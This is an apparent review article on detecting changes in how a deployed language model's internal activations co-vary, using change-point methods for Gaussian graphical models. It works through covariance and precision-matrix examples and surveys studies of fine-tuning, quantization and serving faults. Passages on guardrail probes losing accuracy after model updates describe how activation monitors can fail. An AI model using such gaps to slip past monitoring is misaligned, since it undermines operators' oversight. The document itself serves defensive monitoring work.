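# Detecting changes in how a deployed model's internal activations co-vary, using change-point methods for Gaussian graphical models

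## What is being watched and what counts as a change

Change-point monitoring of activations uses statistics to check whether a deployed neural network still works internally as it did in an earlier period. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Many of them are in the residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its output. There are too many activations to follow at once, so whoever builds a monitor picks a set of internal quantities, called features here. These can be single neurons, the size of an attention head's output, or the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to represent an activation vector using a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

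Each sample is then a list of p numbers, one for each feature. Over many samples, some features rise and fall together and others do not, and the monitor must report when that pattern changes. Statisticians developed methods for detecting such changes in gene expression, brain scans, sensor networks and share prices. No published study appears to have run the full procedure on a language model.

### Three sources of change

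The first is new weights, the parameters that a network learns in training. Developers change them when they fine-tune a model (train it further on new data) or replace it with another version. In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) compared 23 pairs of models, each a base model and a version of it tuned to follow instructions. Both models in a pair processed the same prompts, so the inputs could not account for any difference between them. The ranking of distances between prompts in the final layer shifted by about 25% on Raju's measure. That measure describes how prompts lie relative to one another, which is related to how features co-vary but is not the same quantity.

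New inputs can have a similar effect even when the weights stay fixed. Users may bring other languages or tasks, or the operator may rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) deals with this case for a speech model that stays unchanged. Its monitor takes 1,024 internal numbers from each training recording, summarises them across recordings by a mean and a covariance matrix, and measures how far each new recording falls from that distribution.

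Serving software and hardware are the third source of change. Operators often run a model at lower numerical precision (quantization) to save memory and money. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) compressed hidden states into short fingerprints and compared them with those of a trusted copy run on the same text. Two output tokens were enough to separate 4-bit quantization from correct serving with an AUC above 0.999 (the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty case scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one). Reduced precision therefore changes activations detectably, but the comparison was value by value on matched text, so it doesn't show whether the co-variation of features also changes.

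Smaller numerical differences arise without anyone intending a change. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the last digits of a sum, and that order depends on the type of GPU and on how many requests the server handles together. These differences can grow as a model writes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests of models with different GPU types and batch sizes. According to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across twelve configurations at 16-bit precision, and answer lengths varied by up to 9,000 tokens.

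Researchers disagree on whether to count such differences as changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) treat any systematic difference in a model's outputs as worth reporting, whatever its origin, because it can make research harder to reproduce. Karvonen and colleagues let the verifier pool results from several acceptable hardware set-ups and flag only results outside their range. Pooling looks more workable for a monitor of co-variation, since a routine hardware move could trigger an alarm if the reference was recorded on only one kind of GPU.

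### Who could use it, and when the date is unknown

The method needs activations, so it is limited to the company running a model, anyone hosting an open-weight model (one whose weights are free to download), and auditors to whom a developer grants access. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, distinguish this white-box access from grey-box access, which includes the log probabilities of output tokens, and black-box access, which provides only the tokens. Ordinary customers have black-box access, or at best grey-box access. In the 2025 study, 23% of the reachable endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

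An operator who replaces one model version with another knows when the change happened and only needs to compare the two. Searching for the date makes sense when the inputs shifted, when a fault appeared unnoticed, or when an auditor has stored activations but no record of updates. Even an operator with full records may need to search. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that entered the company's service on August 5, 25 and 26, 2025. User complaints prompted an investigation only in late August, and engineers had no clear way to connect the complaints to particular recent changes. One of the faults, which involved mixed numerical precision, was in the step that selects the next token. That step runs after the model's layers, so the fault might not have affected activations until a wrongly chosen token was fed back as input.

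The dates of changes are even harder to establish from outside. In the 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 live endpoints hourly for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. They had no ground truth to check these against. xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer their enquiries, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. The count therefore suggests that unannounced changes are common, but the actual number is unknown. The study also detected changes from the models' outputs, not their activations.

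### Covariance, precision and a chain of three features

As an example, we use three features, A, B and C, each scaled to have mean zero and variance one. The covariance of two features is the average product of their deviations from their means. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. Because these features have variance one, their correlations equal their covariances. The covariance matrix, Σ, lists the covariance of every pair of features, with the variances on its diagonal.

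Suppose A is directly linked to B, and B to C, each with a correlation of 0.6, but A and C have no direct link. A and C still correlate, at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because both move with B. *Topology Identification and Inference over Graphs* (Mateos, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two genes whose activity correlates only because a third gene regulates both.

The partial correlation removes such indirect effects. To compute it for A and C, we find the best linear prediction of each from all the other monitored features, subtract that prediction, and correlate the remainders. Here the only other feature is B, and the best prediction of both A and C is 0.6B. The remainders A − 0.6B and C − 0.6B have covariance 0.36 − 0.36 − 0.36 + 0.36 = 0, so the partial correlation of A and C is zero.

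The precision matrix, Ω, is the inverse of Σ, and it contains this information for every pair at once. The determinant of Σ in the example is 0.4096. The A–C entry of the inverse is (0.6 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.36) / 0.4096, which is again zero. The two matrices in full:

| | Σ: A | Σ: B | Σ: C | Ω: A | Ω: B | Ω: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.5625 | −0.9375 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.9375 | 2.125 | −0.9375 |
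| C | 0.36 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | −0.9375 | 1.5625 |

The partial correlation between two variables is their off-diagonal entry in Ω divided by the square root of the product of the two matching diagonal entries, with the sign reversed. For A and B this gives 0.9375 / √(1.5625 × 2.125), or about 0.51, somewhat below the plain correlation of 0.6 because C already contains part of the information B gives about A.

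A local change also stays local in the precision matrix. If the A–B correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the rest of the chain stays the same, the A–C correlation falls too, from 0.36 to 0.18, even though the direct relationship between A and C hasn't changed. In Ω, only the A–B entry and the diagonal entries for A and B change. The A–C entry remains zero and the B–C entry remains −0.9375. With hundreds of features, a change in one link can alter many correlations.

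A Gaussian graphical model represents a multivariate normal distribution as a graph. Each feature is a node, and an edge joins two features wherever Ω has a nonzero off-diagonal entry, so the chain has only the edges A–B and B–C. Two features have no edge between them exactly when they are independent given all the other features. According to Mateos and colleagues, this equivalence depends on the Gaussian assumption. Without it, a zero entry rules out only a linear relation between the two features after accounting for the others.

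### The piecewise-constant model

Gibberd and Nelson (2015), in *Regularized Estimation of Piecewise Constant Gaussian Graphical Models*, worked with the version of this model that most later methods share. Samples arrive in order, numbered t = 1 to T. Between change points every sample comes from one normal distribution with a fixed precision matrix. At a change point Ω jumps to a new value and stays there until the next:

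X_t ~ N(0, Ω_k⁻¹) for all t from change point k up to, but not including, change point k + 1.

The index t counts samples, which for a language model might be tokens, requests or stored prompts. Detection delays are therefore also measured in samples rather than hours. *Change-point detection in variance-covariance matrix* (Lin and Poignard, 2026) applies the same scheme to Σ directly. A matrix and its inverse can only change together, so the true change points are the same in both versions. The versions differ in which matrix the analyst assumes to be mostly zeros.

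Ω can change without any change in the means. If the A–C correlation in the chain rises from 0.36 to 0.5 and the other two correlations stay at 0.6, the partial correlation of A and C rises from zero to about 0.22, but every feature keeps its own mean and variance. A monitor that tracks features one at a time would not detect this change. Several existing monitors of model internals track other quantities. For example, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes methods that find directions in activation space associated with a trait and track how far a model moves along them during fine-tuning, which is closer to tracking a mean.

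A shift in means is easy to mistake for a change in co-variation, because the model above fixes the mean at zero. Users meet that condition by subtracting a mean estimated in the reference period, the stretch of data assumed free of changes. If the means of A and C later both rise by half a standard deviation, the average product of the two goes from 0.36 to 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61, and a method that assumes a zero mean will report a change in co-variation that did not occur. Centring each new window of samples on its own mean prevents this false detection but also hides the shift in means, which then needs its own test.

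Methods also differ in whether they work offline or online. Offline detection searches the complete record, up to time T, for the times at which Ω changed. Online detection runs as samples arrive and aims to raise an alarm soon after a change. In *Sequential change-point detection in high-dimensional Gaussian graphical models* (Keshavarz, Michailidis and Atchadé, 2018), an online decision about time t can use samples only up to t + w, where w is a delay fixed in advance. Online detection is harder because the samples collected since the change are usually far too few to estimate the new Ω.

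### What the standard methods assume

Keshavarz and colleagues assume independent Gaussian samples. Activations are not Gaussian, since an SAE latent is zero on most inputs, and they are not independent, since neighbouring tokens are related. Other papers partly relax these assumptions. Gibberd and Roy (2017), in *Multiple Changepoint Estimation in High-Dimensional Gaussian Graphical Models*, extend one of their results to sub-Gaussian data, meaning data whose extreme values are no more frequent than a normal distribution allows. *Divide and Conquer Dynamic Programming* (2023) requires normality only for the second of its two steps. Lin, Poignard and colleagues (2024), in *Change Point Detection in Precision Matrices with D-trace Loss*, replace the Gaussian likelihood with a simpler loss function and also permit dependence between samples, provided that the dependence fades exponentially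 fast with distance and that extreme values are rare enough.

The precision matrix Ω must also be sparse and well-conditioned. Sparse means that most pairs of features have no edge. With 1,024 features there are 523,776 pairs, and without sparsity an analyst with fewer samples than features cannot estimate Ω. Well-conditioned means that no feature is close to being a linear combination of the others. If two features with variance one correlate at 0.98, their diagonal entries in Ω are about 25. At 0.99, a difference that sampling error can easily produce, the entries are about 50. The monitor in the deepfake study uses a regularised covariance matrix for this reason, since the variance in its speech model can concentrate in a few of the 1,024 directions.

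A change must be large enough to detect, and methods differ in the kind of change they are designed for. The test of Keshavarz and colleagues suits changes that affect many entries of Ω at once. *Online detection of local abrupt changes in high-dimensional Gaussian graphical models* (2020) addresses changes in only a few edges. Nobody yet knows which kind of change better describes a fine-tuned language model, so choosing between the methods is a guess for now.

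Finally, changes must be abrupt and separated by long stable stretches. Gibberd and Roy assume the shortest stretch grows in proportion to the length of the record. In Lin and colleagues' theory, the required length grows at least with the square of the number of features, so doubling the features requires at least four times as many samples between changes. Keshavarz and colleagues' method needs an initial period without changes to estimate the first Ω.

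In a real deployment, the covariance may change gradually. Anthropic releases new code to small groups of users first, and its first fault misrouted 0.8% of requests to one of its models on August 5, then 16% in the worst hour of August 31. If the misrouted requests had their own covariance matrix but the same means as the rest, the pooled matrix would at first have moved only 0.8% of the way towards it, too little for most tests to detect, and then drifted further instead of jumping once. Data recorded separately for each server group would fit the change-point model better, since the switch is abrupt within the affected group.

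## Evidence that co-variation carries information and that training changes it

A monitor of co-variation is worth building only if the co-variation depends on what a model is doing and changes when the model is fine-tuned or similarly modified. Researchers have partly measured both effects, mostly for other purposes, such as predicting a model's errors or showing that one model derives from another. They used plain correlations, eigenvalues or means, and none tested whether a precision matrix had changed, so the evidence for this monitor is indirect.

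### Correlations vary with the text

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) introduced graph probing in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*. They treat each entry of a layer's hidden vector as a neuron, so GPT-2 has 768 neurons per layer. They ran about 10,000 web texts, each 256 to 1,024 tokens long, through each model and recorded every neuron's value at every token. For each text, they computed the correlation between every pair of neurons in a layer, which gave one correlation matrix per text. They then trained a probe, a simple model that estimates a quantity from a model's internal values, to predict each text's perplexity from its matrix. Perplexity measures how poorly the language model predicted the text's tokens.

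On texts held out from training, the probes' predictions accounted for 85% to 91% of the variation in perplexity (an R² of 0.85 to 0.91) for GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Probes that took activations as input accounted for only 39% to 43%. Because a correlation ignores each neuron's mean and variance, co-variation must contain information about how well the model is predicting the text.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret. A probe receives 768 × 768 = 589,824 numbers from GPT-2's correlation matrix but only 768 from one activation vector. Text length may also contribute to the gap. Correlations over 256 tokens are noisier than correlations over 1,024, and models tend to predict longer texts better because later tokens have more context. A probe could therefore use the noise to infer the text's length, and use the length to predict perplexity. Zheng and colleagues report no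 result with length held fixed.

Most of the information is in the strongest correlations. Removing the weakest 90% barely affected the predictions, and R² stayed above 0.6 with only 1% of the edges left. This suggests that a monitor might not need to track all half a million pairs, but it doesn't show that the precision matrix Ω is sparse, which is what the standard methods assume. In the three-feature chain, A and C correlate at 0.36 although their entry in Ω is zero, and two features can also be uncorrelated when their entry in Ω is nonzero. The covariance matrix of a single short text also can't be inverted without regularisation, because with 256 tokens and 768 neurons its rank is at most 255.

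In all these experiments the weights stayed fixed and only the text varied, so the results apply to shifts in a model's inputs, not to fine-tuning. A further test with Qwen2.5-0.5B suggests how large such shifts might be. Zheng and colleagues averaged the correlation matrices for exam questions in each of ten subjects and compared the averages. Every pair of subjects correlated above 0.9. Mathematics, physics and engineering correlated above 0.98 with one another but below 0.95 with law. Most of the pattern is therefore common to all subjects, and a smaller part depends on the topic. If users began asking more about law, the pooled correlations would probably change even if the model did not. An operator trying to detect new weights would have to average over many texts or use a fixed prompt set (a stored set of inputs run through each version of the model).

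The study also intervened on five Qwen2.5 models by zeroing the 1% of neurons in a middle layer that had the strongest connections to other neurons. Accuracy on a general-knowledge benchmark dropped by 45% in the smallest model and 70% in the largest, compared with less than 1% when the zeroed neurons were chosen at random. Highly connected neurons clearly matter, but zeroing a neuron removes its activation along with its correlations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model depends on the correlations themselves.

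### Correlations between attention heads

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer layer that carry information from one token position to another. Transformers have far fewer heads than neurons (GPT-2 Small has 144 heads). In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) measured each head's activity at a token by the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream, and correlated these lengths between heads over a large sample of text.

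All heads in a layer read the same residual stream, which inflates the correlations between them. To reduce this effect, Li and colleagues used linear regression to predict each head's activity from the norm (length) of the residual-stream vector at the same token, then correlated the remainders. They call the result partial functional connectivity. The calculation is the one used above for A, B and C, except that it removes the effect of the norm and not the effects of the other heads. Two heads that correlate only because both follow a third will still correlate, so these values are not the partial correlations that Ω encodes.

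A control with random weights indicates that the correlations reflect what a model has learned. Li and colleagues used an algorithm to group GPT-2 Small's attention heads by their correlations alone, then compared the groups with the roles that earlier researchers had assigned to 26 heads by intervening on the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.37 for the trained model and 0.05 for a model with the same architecture and random weights, given the same text. Shuffling the role labels gave about 0.17 on average. The groups are far from a complete match with the known roles, but training must have produced the difference between the two models.

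The study then compared GPT-2 Small with Pythia-160M, which both have 12 layers of 12 heads, on the same 100,000 tokens. Their correlation matrices differed visibly, including in the balance between correlations within a layer and across layers. The study also compared each model's correlations with a measure of how strongly one head's output can feed into a later head, computed from the weights alone. In GPT-2 Small, the correlation between the two was 0.20 in both the middle and late layers. In Pythia-160M, it was 0.40 in the early layers and −0.07 in the late layers.

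Different organisations trained these two models from scratch on different data, with different tokenizers and different ways of encoding position, so the fifth head of layer 3 in one has no particular counterpart in the other. Fine-tuning starts from existing weights and usually changes them much less. Each head can therefore be compared with the same head before fine-tuning, but the difference to detect is also likely to be much smaller. The comparison shows that head correlations can distinguish two unrelated models, which is an easier task than the monitor's.

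### Patterns that survive fine-tuning

A monitor would be of little use for detecting new weights if fine-tuning left co-activation intact. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that fine-tuning does leave it intact. Liu, Ning and colleagues looked for patterns that persist through further training because they wanted a fingerprint that would let a developer show that someone else's model derives from its own.

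Their method takes the outputs of a transformer layer for ten texts and uses independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals, to find 64 groups of neurons that activate together. It averages the activity in each group at each token, which gives 64 curves per text. After doing this for two models on the same texts, it correlates every curve from one model with every curve from the other, averages over the texts, and takes the highest of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 values as the score. The base and chat versions of LLaMA2-7B scored 0.95, and those of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.96. The chat version of LLaMA2-7B compared with other models as follows:

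| Compared with LLaMA2-7B-chat | Origin | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-v1.5 | LLaMA2, tuned on 370 million tokens | 0.60 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | LLaMA2, tuned on 13 billion tokens | 0.96 |
| Code Llama | LLaMA2, tuned on 500 billion tokens | 0.92 |
| Llemma | LLaMA2, tuned on 700 billion tokens | 0.83 |
| Amber | trained separately | 0.30 |
| OpenLLaMA | trained separately | 0.21 |

Some co-activation patterns evidently persist through heavy fine-tuning. This counts against sensitivity, though less than the scores suggest, because the score is a maximum and would stay high if one group of neurons kept its behaviour and the other 63 changed completely. The score also doesn't track the amount of change. For example, Vicuna had the least additional training of the four tuned models but the lowest score. When Liu and colleagues deleted half the parameters of two models by various methods, the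 resulting models still scored between 0.50 and 0.97 against the originals. Low sensitivity to such changes is useful for fingerprinting a model but is a drawback when monitoring it for changes.

The score also compares a group's activity in one model with a group's activity in another, while a covariance matrix compares features within one model. The score can therefore be high even when the covariances have changed. Suppose that fine-tuning replaces feature A with 0.95A plus new variation, and feature C with 0.95C plus new variation. The new parts are uncorrelated with the original A and C, and all features have variance one before and after. Each feature then correlates at 0.95 with its earlier self. If the new parts are independent of each other, the correlation between A and C falls from 0.36 to 0.95² × 0.36 ≈ 0.32. If they are identical, it rises to 0.42, and if they are exact opposites,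 it falls to 0.23. With 1,000 independent samples, the standard error of such a correlation is about 0.03, so a monitor could detect the larger of these changes even though each feature looks almost the same as before.

Zheng and colleagues report a similar kind of persistence. They trained two encoders to match correlation graphs from two versions of Pythia-160M whenever the graphs came from the same text. The matching score (the chance that a true pair ranks above a false one) was still above 0.96 when the versions were 16,000 training steps apart. But pairs of models from different families also scored 0.87 to 0.92. The score measures whether a correlation graph still identifies its text, and it can stay high despite a consistent change in the correlations, because the encoders are trained afresh for each pair of models and can learn to compensate. In a separate experiment on image captions,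 the language model LLaMA and LLaVA, an image-and-text model built on it, scored only 0.68 when both processed text. Extensive retraining can therefore reorganise the correlations, although this score is hard to compare with the others because it comes from a different dataset.

### Changes in the covariance matrix during training

More direct evidence comes from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix Σ, which give the variance along each of its principal directions. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, summarised them by an effective rank. If p_i is the share of the total variance along direction i, then

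effective rank = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i),

where Σ_i denotes a sum over directions. Three uncorrelated features of equal variance have an effective rank of 3. The A–B–C chain has eigenvalues of about 2.05, 0.64 and 0.31, which give 2.28.

The researchers followed Tülu-3.1, a model built on Llama-3.1-8B, through three stages of training. Effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example answers. It rose again during direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check. The eigenvalues depend only on Σ, so any change in them means that Σ has changed. This is the most relevant result so far for the monitor, although it comes from one model, measured at the last token and in the last layer.

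Eigenvalues can also stay the same while the relationships between features change. If the chain became A–C–B, so that the correlation of 0.36 was between A and B, the eigenvalues would be identical, but the A–B edge would be replaced by an A–C edge. A monitor of individual entries could therefore detect changes that effective rank misses. The measurements on Tülu do not show which entries changed or how many.

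Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, also examined the directions in which activations vary. For two undesirable behaviours, repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), they selected a small set of neurons and found the few principal directions that contain most of the variation when the model shows the behaviour. SFT moved these directions substantially. Reinforcement learning mostly preserved them and changed how often the model entered the region they define, or how strongly that region affected the output. Together with the effective-rank results, this suggests that SFT may be easier to detect with a covariance monitor than reinforcement learning. This is tentative because redistributing variance within unchanged directions also alters Σ, and because Wang and colleagues selected neurons for their link to a behaviour, which a general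 monitor would not do.

Studies of the weights don't establish whether training changes co-variation. *GRRR* (2026) reports that both SFT and reinforcement learning leave the singular values of weight matrices almost unchanged, even when the resulting models behave differently. (Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches its input in different directions.) *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports much larger distortions under SFT than under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Even constant singular values would not imply constant co-variation. A layer with weight matrix W turns inputs with covariance S into outputs with covariance W S Wᵀ. Multiplying W on the right by a rotation Q keeps its singular values but changes the output covariance to W Q S Qᵀ Wᵀ, which generally differs from W S Wᵀ.

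Li, Agrawal and colleagues also restricted Pythia-1B's representations to the ten directions of highest variance, and accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 0.838 to 0.225. When they removed those ten directions instead, accuracy was 0.849. The directions with little variance therefore contain much of what the model needs. This bears on the choice of the precision matrix Ω over the covariance matrix Σ, because inverting a covariance matrix turns a variance of 0.01 into 100. Ω thus gives more weight to the low-variance directions, but also to the errors in estimating them.

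### Raw activations and SAE latents in Gemma

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) directly compared activations before and after fine-tuning. Chopra trained a fresh copy of Gemma 3 1B on each of four tasks: logical inference, arithmetic, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The first three tasks had 2,000 training examples each, and the last had 50. Chopra then ran each copy and the original model on held-out examples of that copy's task and measured the cosine similarity between their activations at each token, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

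In the residual stream, the similarity never fell below 0.960. Chopra then passed the activations through an SAE that Google had trained on the original model and compared the latents. On the inference task, their similarity fell to 0.874 at layer 7, 0.830 at layer 13 and 0.557 at layer 22 (the paper's introduction gives 0.509 for layer 22, without stating the SAE's size). Chopra concludes that stable activations hide a large change in meaning.

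Part of the gap may come from the SAE and from the cosine measure. A latent in this type of SAE is zero until its input passes a learned threshold. If the threshold is 1 and fine-tuning lowers the input by 4%, from 1.02 to 0.98, the latent drops from 1.02 to 0. The SAE also learned its dictionary from the original model and may represent the tuned model's activations poorly. Chopra doesn't report a control that shifts the original activations by the same distance in random directions and measures how far the latents fall, so we can't tell how much of the fall to 0.557 is specific to fine-tuning.

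The raw cosine of 0.96 may also understate the change. Two vectors of equal length with that cosine differ by √(2 − 2 × 0.96) ≈ 0.28 of their length, which is not negligible. Activations also often share a large constant part. If this part made up 90% of the squared length and didn't change, a cosine of only 0.6 in the part that varies between tokens would still give a total cosine of 0.96, since 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. The 90% is hypothetical, but the SAE subtracts a constant vector before computing its latents, so centring alone could explain some of the difference. A covariance monitor also works on centred data, so a high raw cosine is weak evidence that the monitor would find nothing.

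Neither cosine measures co-variation. A constant vector added to every activation lowers the cosine and leaves Σ exactly as it was. Chopra's analysis of the differences is more useful here. Write the tuned activation as h + δ, where h is the original activation and δ the difference at the same token. Then

Cov(h + δ) = Cov(h) + Cov(h, δ) + Cov(δ, h) + Cov(δ).

After Chopra subtracted the average of δ, a single direction accounted for 68% to 79% of the variance in what remained at layer 7 in three of the tasks, and 17% to 33% at layer 22 in all four. So δ varied from token to token, and unless the terms in the equation happen to cancel, fine-tuning changed the covariance matrix. At layer 7 the change would lie mostly along one direction. Such a direction usually involves many neurons, in which case many entries of Σ would change slightly, and a test designed for a few altered edges would be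 poorly suited to detecting the change.

Fine-tuning may not have altered the late layers most, even though they drift more, because each layer adds to the residual stream and a change made early can still be present at the end. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) put original layers back into fine-tuned models and measured how much performance fell. In five chat models, the layers whose restoration reduced performance most tended to be those where, before fine-tuning, the representation already changed most from one layer to the next. In LLaMA2-7B-chat, these were between layers 8 and 14 of 32.

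### Shifts in the mean

Simpler statistics may already reveal fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examines 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, such as giving risky financial advice or treating false claims about baking as true. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts, took the difference between the two models' activations at the first five tokens in a middle layer, and averaged it over the texts. Adding the resulting vector to the tuned model's activations during generation made its answers resemble the fine-tuning data.

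They also gave an AI agent the information extracted from these averages and asked it to work out what each model had been tuned for. Using five test prompts of its own, the agent identified the general purpose of 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no averages. So for narrow fine-tuning, the mean can show that a model changed and roughly how. It is also far easier to monitor, since there is only one mean per feature.

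The trace weakens when the training is less narrow. Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data, and the trace shrank considerably even when web text made up only one part in eleven. When the two were mixed equally, the agent could no longer reliably name the topic. Broad chat tuning left little or no trace. Most commercial updates are probably closer to chat tuning than to training on a thousand documents about cakes, so monitoring the mean may fail in the cases that matter to most operators. However, these tests measured whether the average difference was interpretable, and a shift too vague to interpret could still be large enough to detect.

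A change that is large but rare should be easier to detect in the covariance than in the means. Suppose two features are independent with variance one, and that after an update both rise by three standard deviations on the same 1% of inputs. Each mean rises by only 0.03, while their covariance rises from zero to 0.01 × 0.99 × 3² ≈ 0.09. With 10,000 independent samples and a known reference, both estimates have a standard error of about 0.01, so the mean moves by three standard errors and the covariance by nearly nine. For 1,024 features, keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% requires a threshold of about 4.1 standard errors when checking every mean and 5.3 when checking every pair. The covariance still exceeds its threshold, but the mean does not. If the features instead rise by half a standard deviation on 6% of inputs, the means move by the same 0.03 but the covariance by only 0.014,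 so the change is harder to detect in the covariance than in the means. How detectors based on the two signals compare after broad fine-tuning will depend on which of these patterns it produces, which nobody has yet measured.

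## Choosing the variables and collecting the samples

An operator could monitor almost any number inside a model. The choice determines how many samples the monitor needs, whether anyone can interpret its edges, and whether the same features still exist after an update. The main candidates are:

| Feature | Typical p | What an edge means | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream coordinates | 1,024 to 4,096 per layer | Little, because the axes are partly arbitrary | Same positions, but possibly rotated axes |
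| Neurons | Often about four times the residual width per layer | Two neurons respond together, for any of several reasons | Same positions after fine-tuning |
| Attention-head output norms | 144 to about 1,000 per model | Two heads write strongly at the same tokens | Same positions after fine-tuning |
| Principal components | 50 to 500, by choice | Nothing in the reference data; a new edge indicates a change | Comparable only if the directions stay fixed |
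| SAE latents | 16,384 to 262,144 before selection | Two concepts occur together or exclude each other | Comparable only with the same SAE |
| Probe scores | One per trained probe | Two labelled properties go together | Same label, but a less reliable score |

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) gives the range of residual widths in the table, though the largest models are wider. With 4,096 coordinates there are 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 = 8,386,560 pairs. Even if a stable pair crossed the alarm threshold by chance only once in a million checks, each check of all the pairs would produce about eight false detections.

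### What an edge would mean

Neurons here are the units in the hidden layer of a transformer's feed-forward blocks, though Zheng and colleagues used the word for residual coordinates. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so an edge between two neurons could come from any pairing of one neuron's concepts with the other's.

SAE latents come closer to representing one concept each, but the edges between them partly reflect how the SAE divides concepts among latents. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, recorded whether each latent was active and fitted an Ising model, which does for on/off variables roughly what a Gaussian graphical model does for continuous ones. The edges are positive when a group of latents jointly represents a continuous concept such as temperature, and negative when each latent covers only part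 of the range, because an input that activates one then usually doesn't activate the others.

An SAE can also blend correlated concepts. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with five known features, an average of two of which were active at a time. An SAE with an average of 2 active latents recovered every feature. With an average of 1.8, four of the latents each absorbed part of the fifth feature, which correlated with the other four. The paper concludes that most SAEs in common use have too few active latents, so some edges between their latents may come from this blending.

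Probe scores have the clearest meaning, because each probe is trained to recognise a labelled property, such as a harmful request. But they can become less accurate when the model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models and tested them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. The AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 1% to 3% of cases after quantization, but in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning with LoRA and related methods, which train a small set of added weights. Retraining the probes recovered most of the lost AUC, so the information was still in the activations but in a different direction.

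The distribution of a probe's scores can change even if the probe still ranks prompts correctly. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a threshold that about 1% of harmless prompts exceeded and reapplied it after public model updates. In the worst case, 15% of the same prompts exceeded it, although the AUC changed by at most 0.0058 in the main comparisons. A change in the mean score could not explain these results without a change in the spread as well. The variance of the scores is a diagonal entry of Σ, so a covariance monitor could detect some changes that a check on AUC would miss.

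Principal components are uncorrelated in the reference data by construction, so Ω starts with no edges and any edge that appears later is evidence of a change. The operator must keep using the reference directions, because components recomputed from new data would also be uncorrelated. Keeping only the leading components discards the low-variance directions, and Li, Agrawal and colleagues found that a model needs those directions.

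Another option is to describe each input by its similarity to stored examples. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) uses the angles between an input's activation vector and those of 300 "anchor" inputs, all computed with the same model. Each feature then refers to the same anchor in every model version. However, two similar anchors give nearly identical features, which makes Σ hard to invert, and an edge between two anchors is hard to interpret.

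### Why the axes matter

The axes of the residual stream are partly arbitrary because later layers read it only through weight matrices, as *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) argues. If a layer multiplies the stream h by a matrix W, and Q is a rotation, then (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW, so a model with a rotated stream and matching weights computes the same thing. The only obstacle is normalization, which can treat coordinates separately. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) extends the result to every invertible change of axes in an idealised network. In practice, trained models do favour some axes, which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) attributes to Adam, the usual training algorithm. There is a stronger case for treating neurons as natural axes, because the network applies its nonlinear function to each one separately.

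Rotating the axes can create or remove edges. Two independent features, X with variance 4 and Y with variance 1, have no edge between them. A 45-degree rotation gives (X + Y)/√2 and (X − Y)/√2, each with variance 2.5. Their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so their correlation is 0.6 and they have an edge. Rotating back removes it. An edge is therefore interpretable only if the two features mean something on their own, and we usually learn little from an edge between residual coordinates 17 and 305.

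Detecting that something changed is a different matter. For a sample x with mean zero, the log-likelihood ratio between a new covariance matrix Σ₁ and the reference Σ₀ is

½ [ln(det Σ₀ / det Σ₁) + xᵀ(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹)x].

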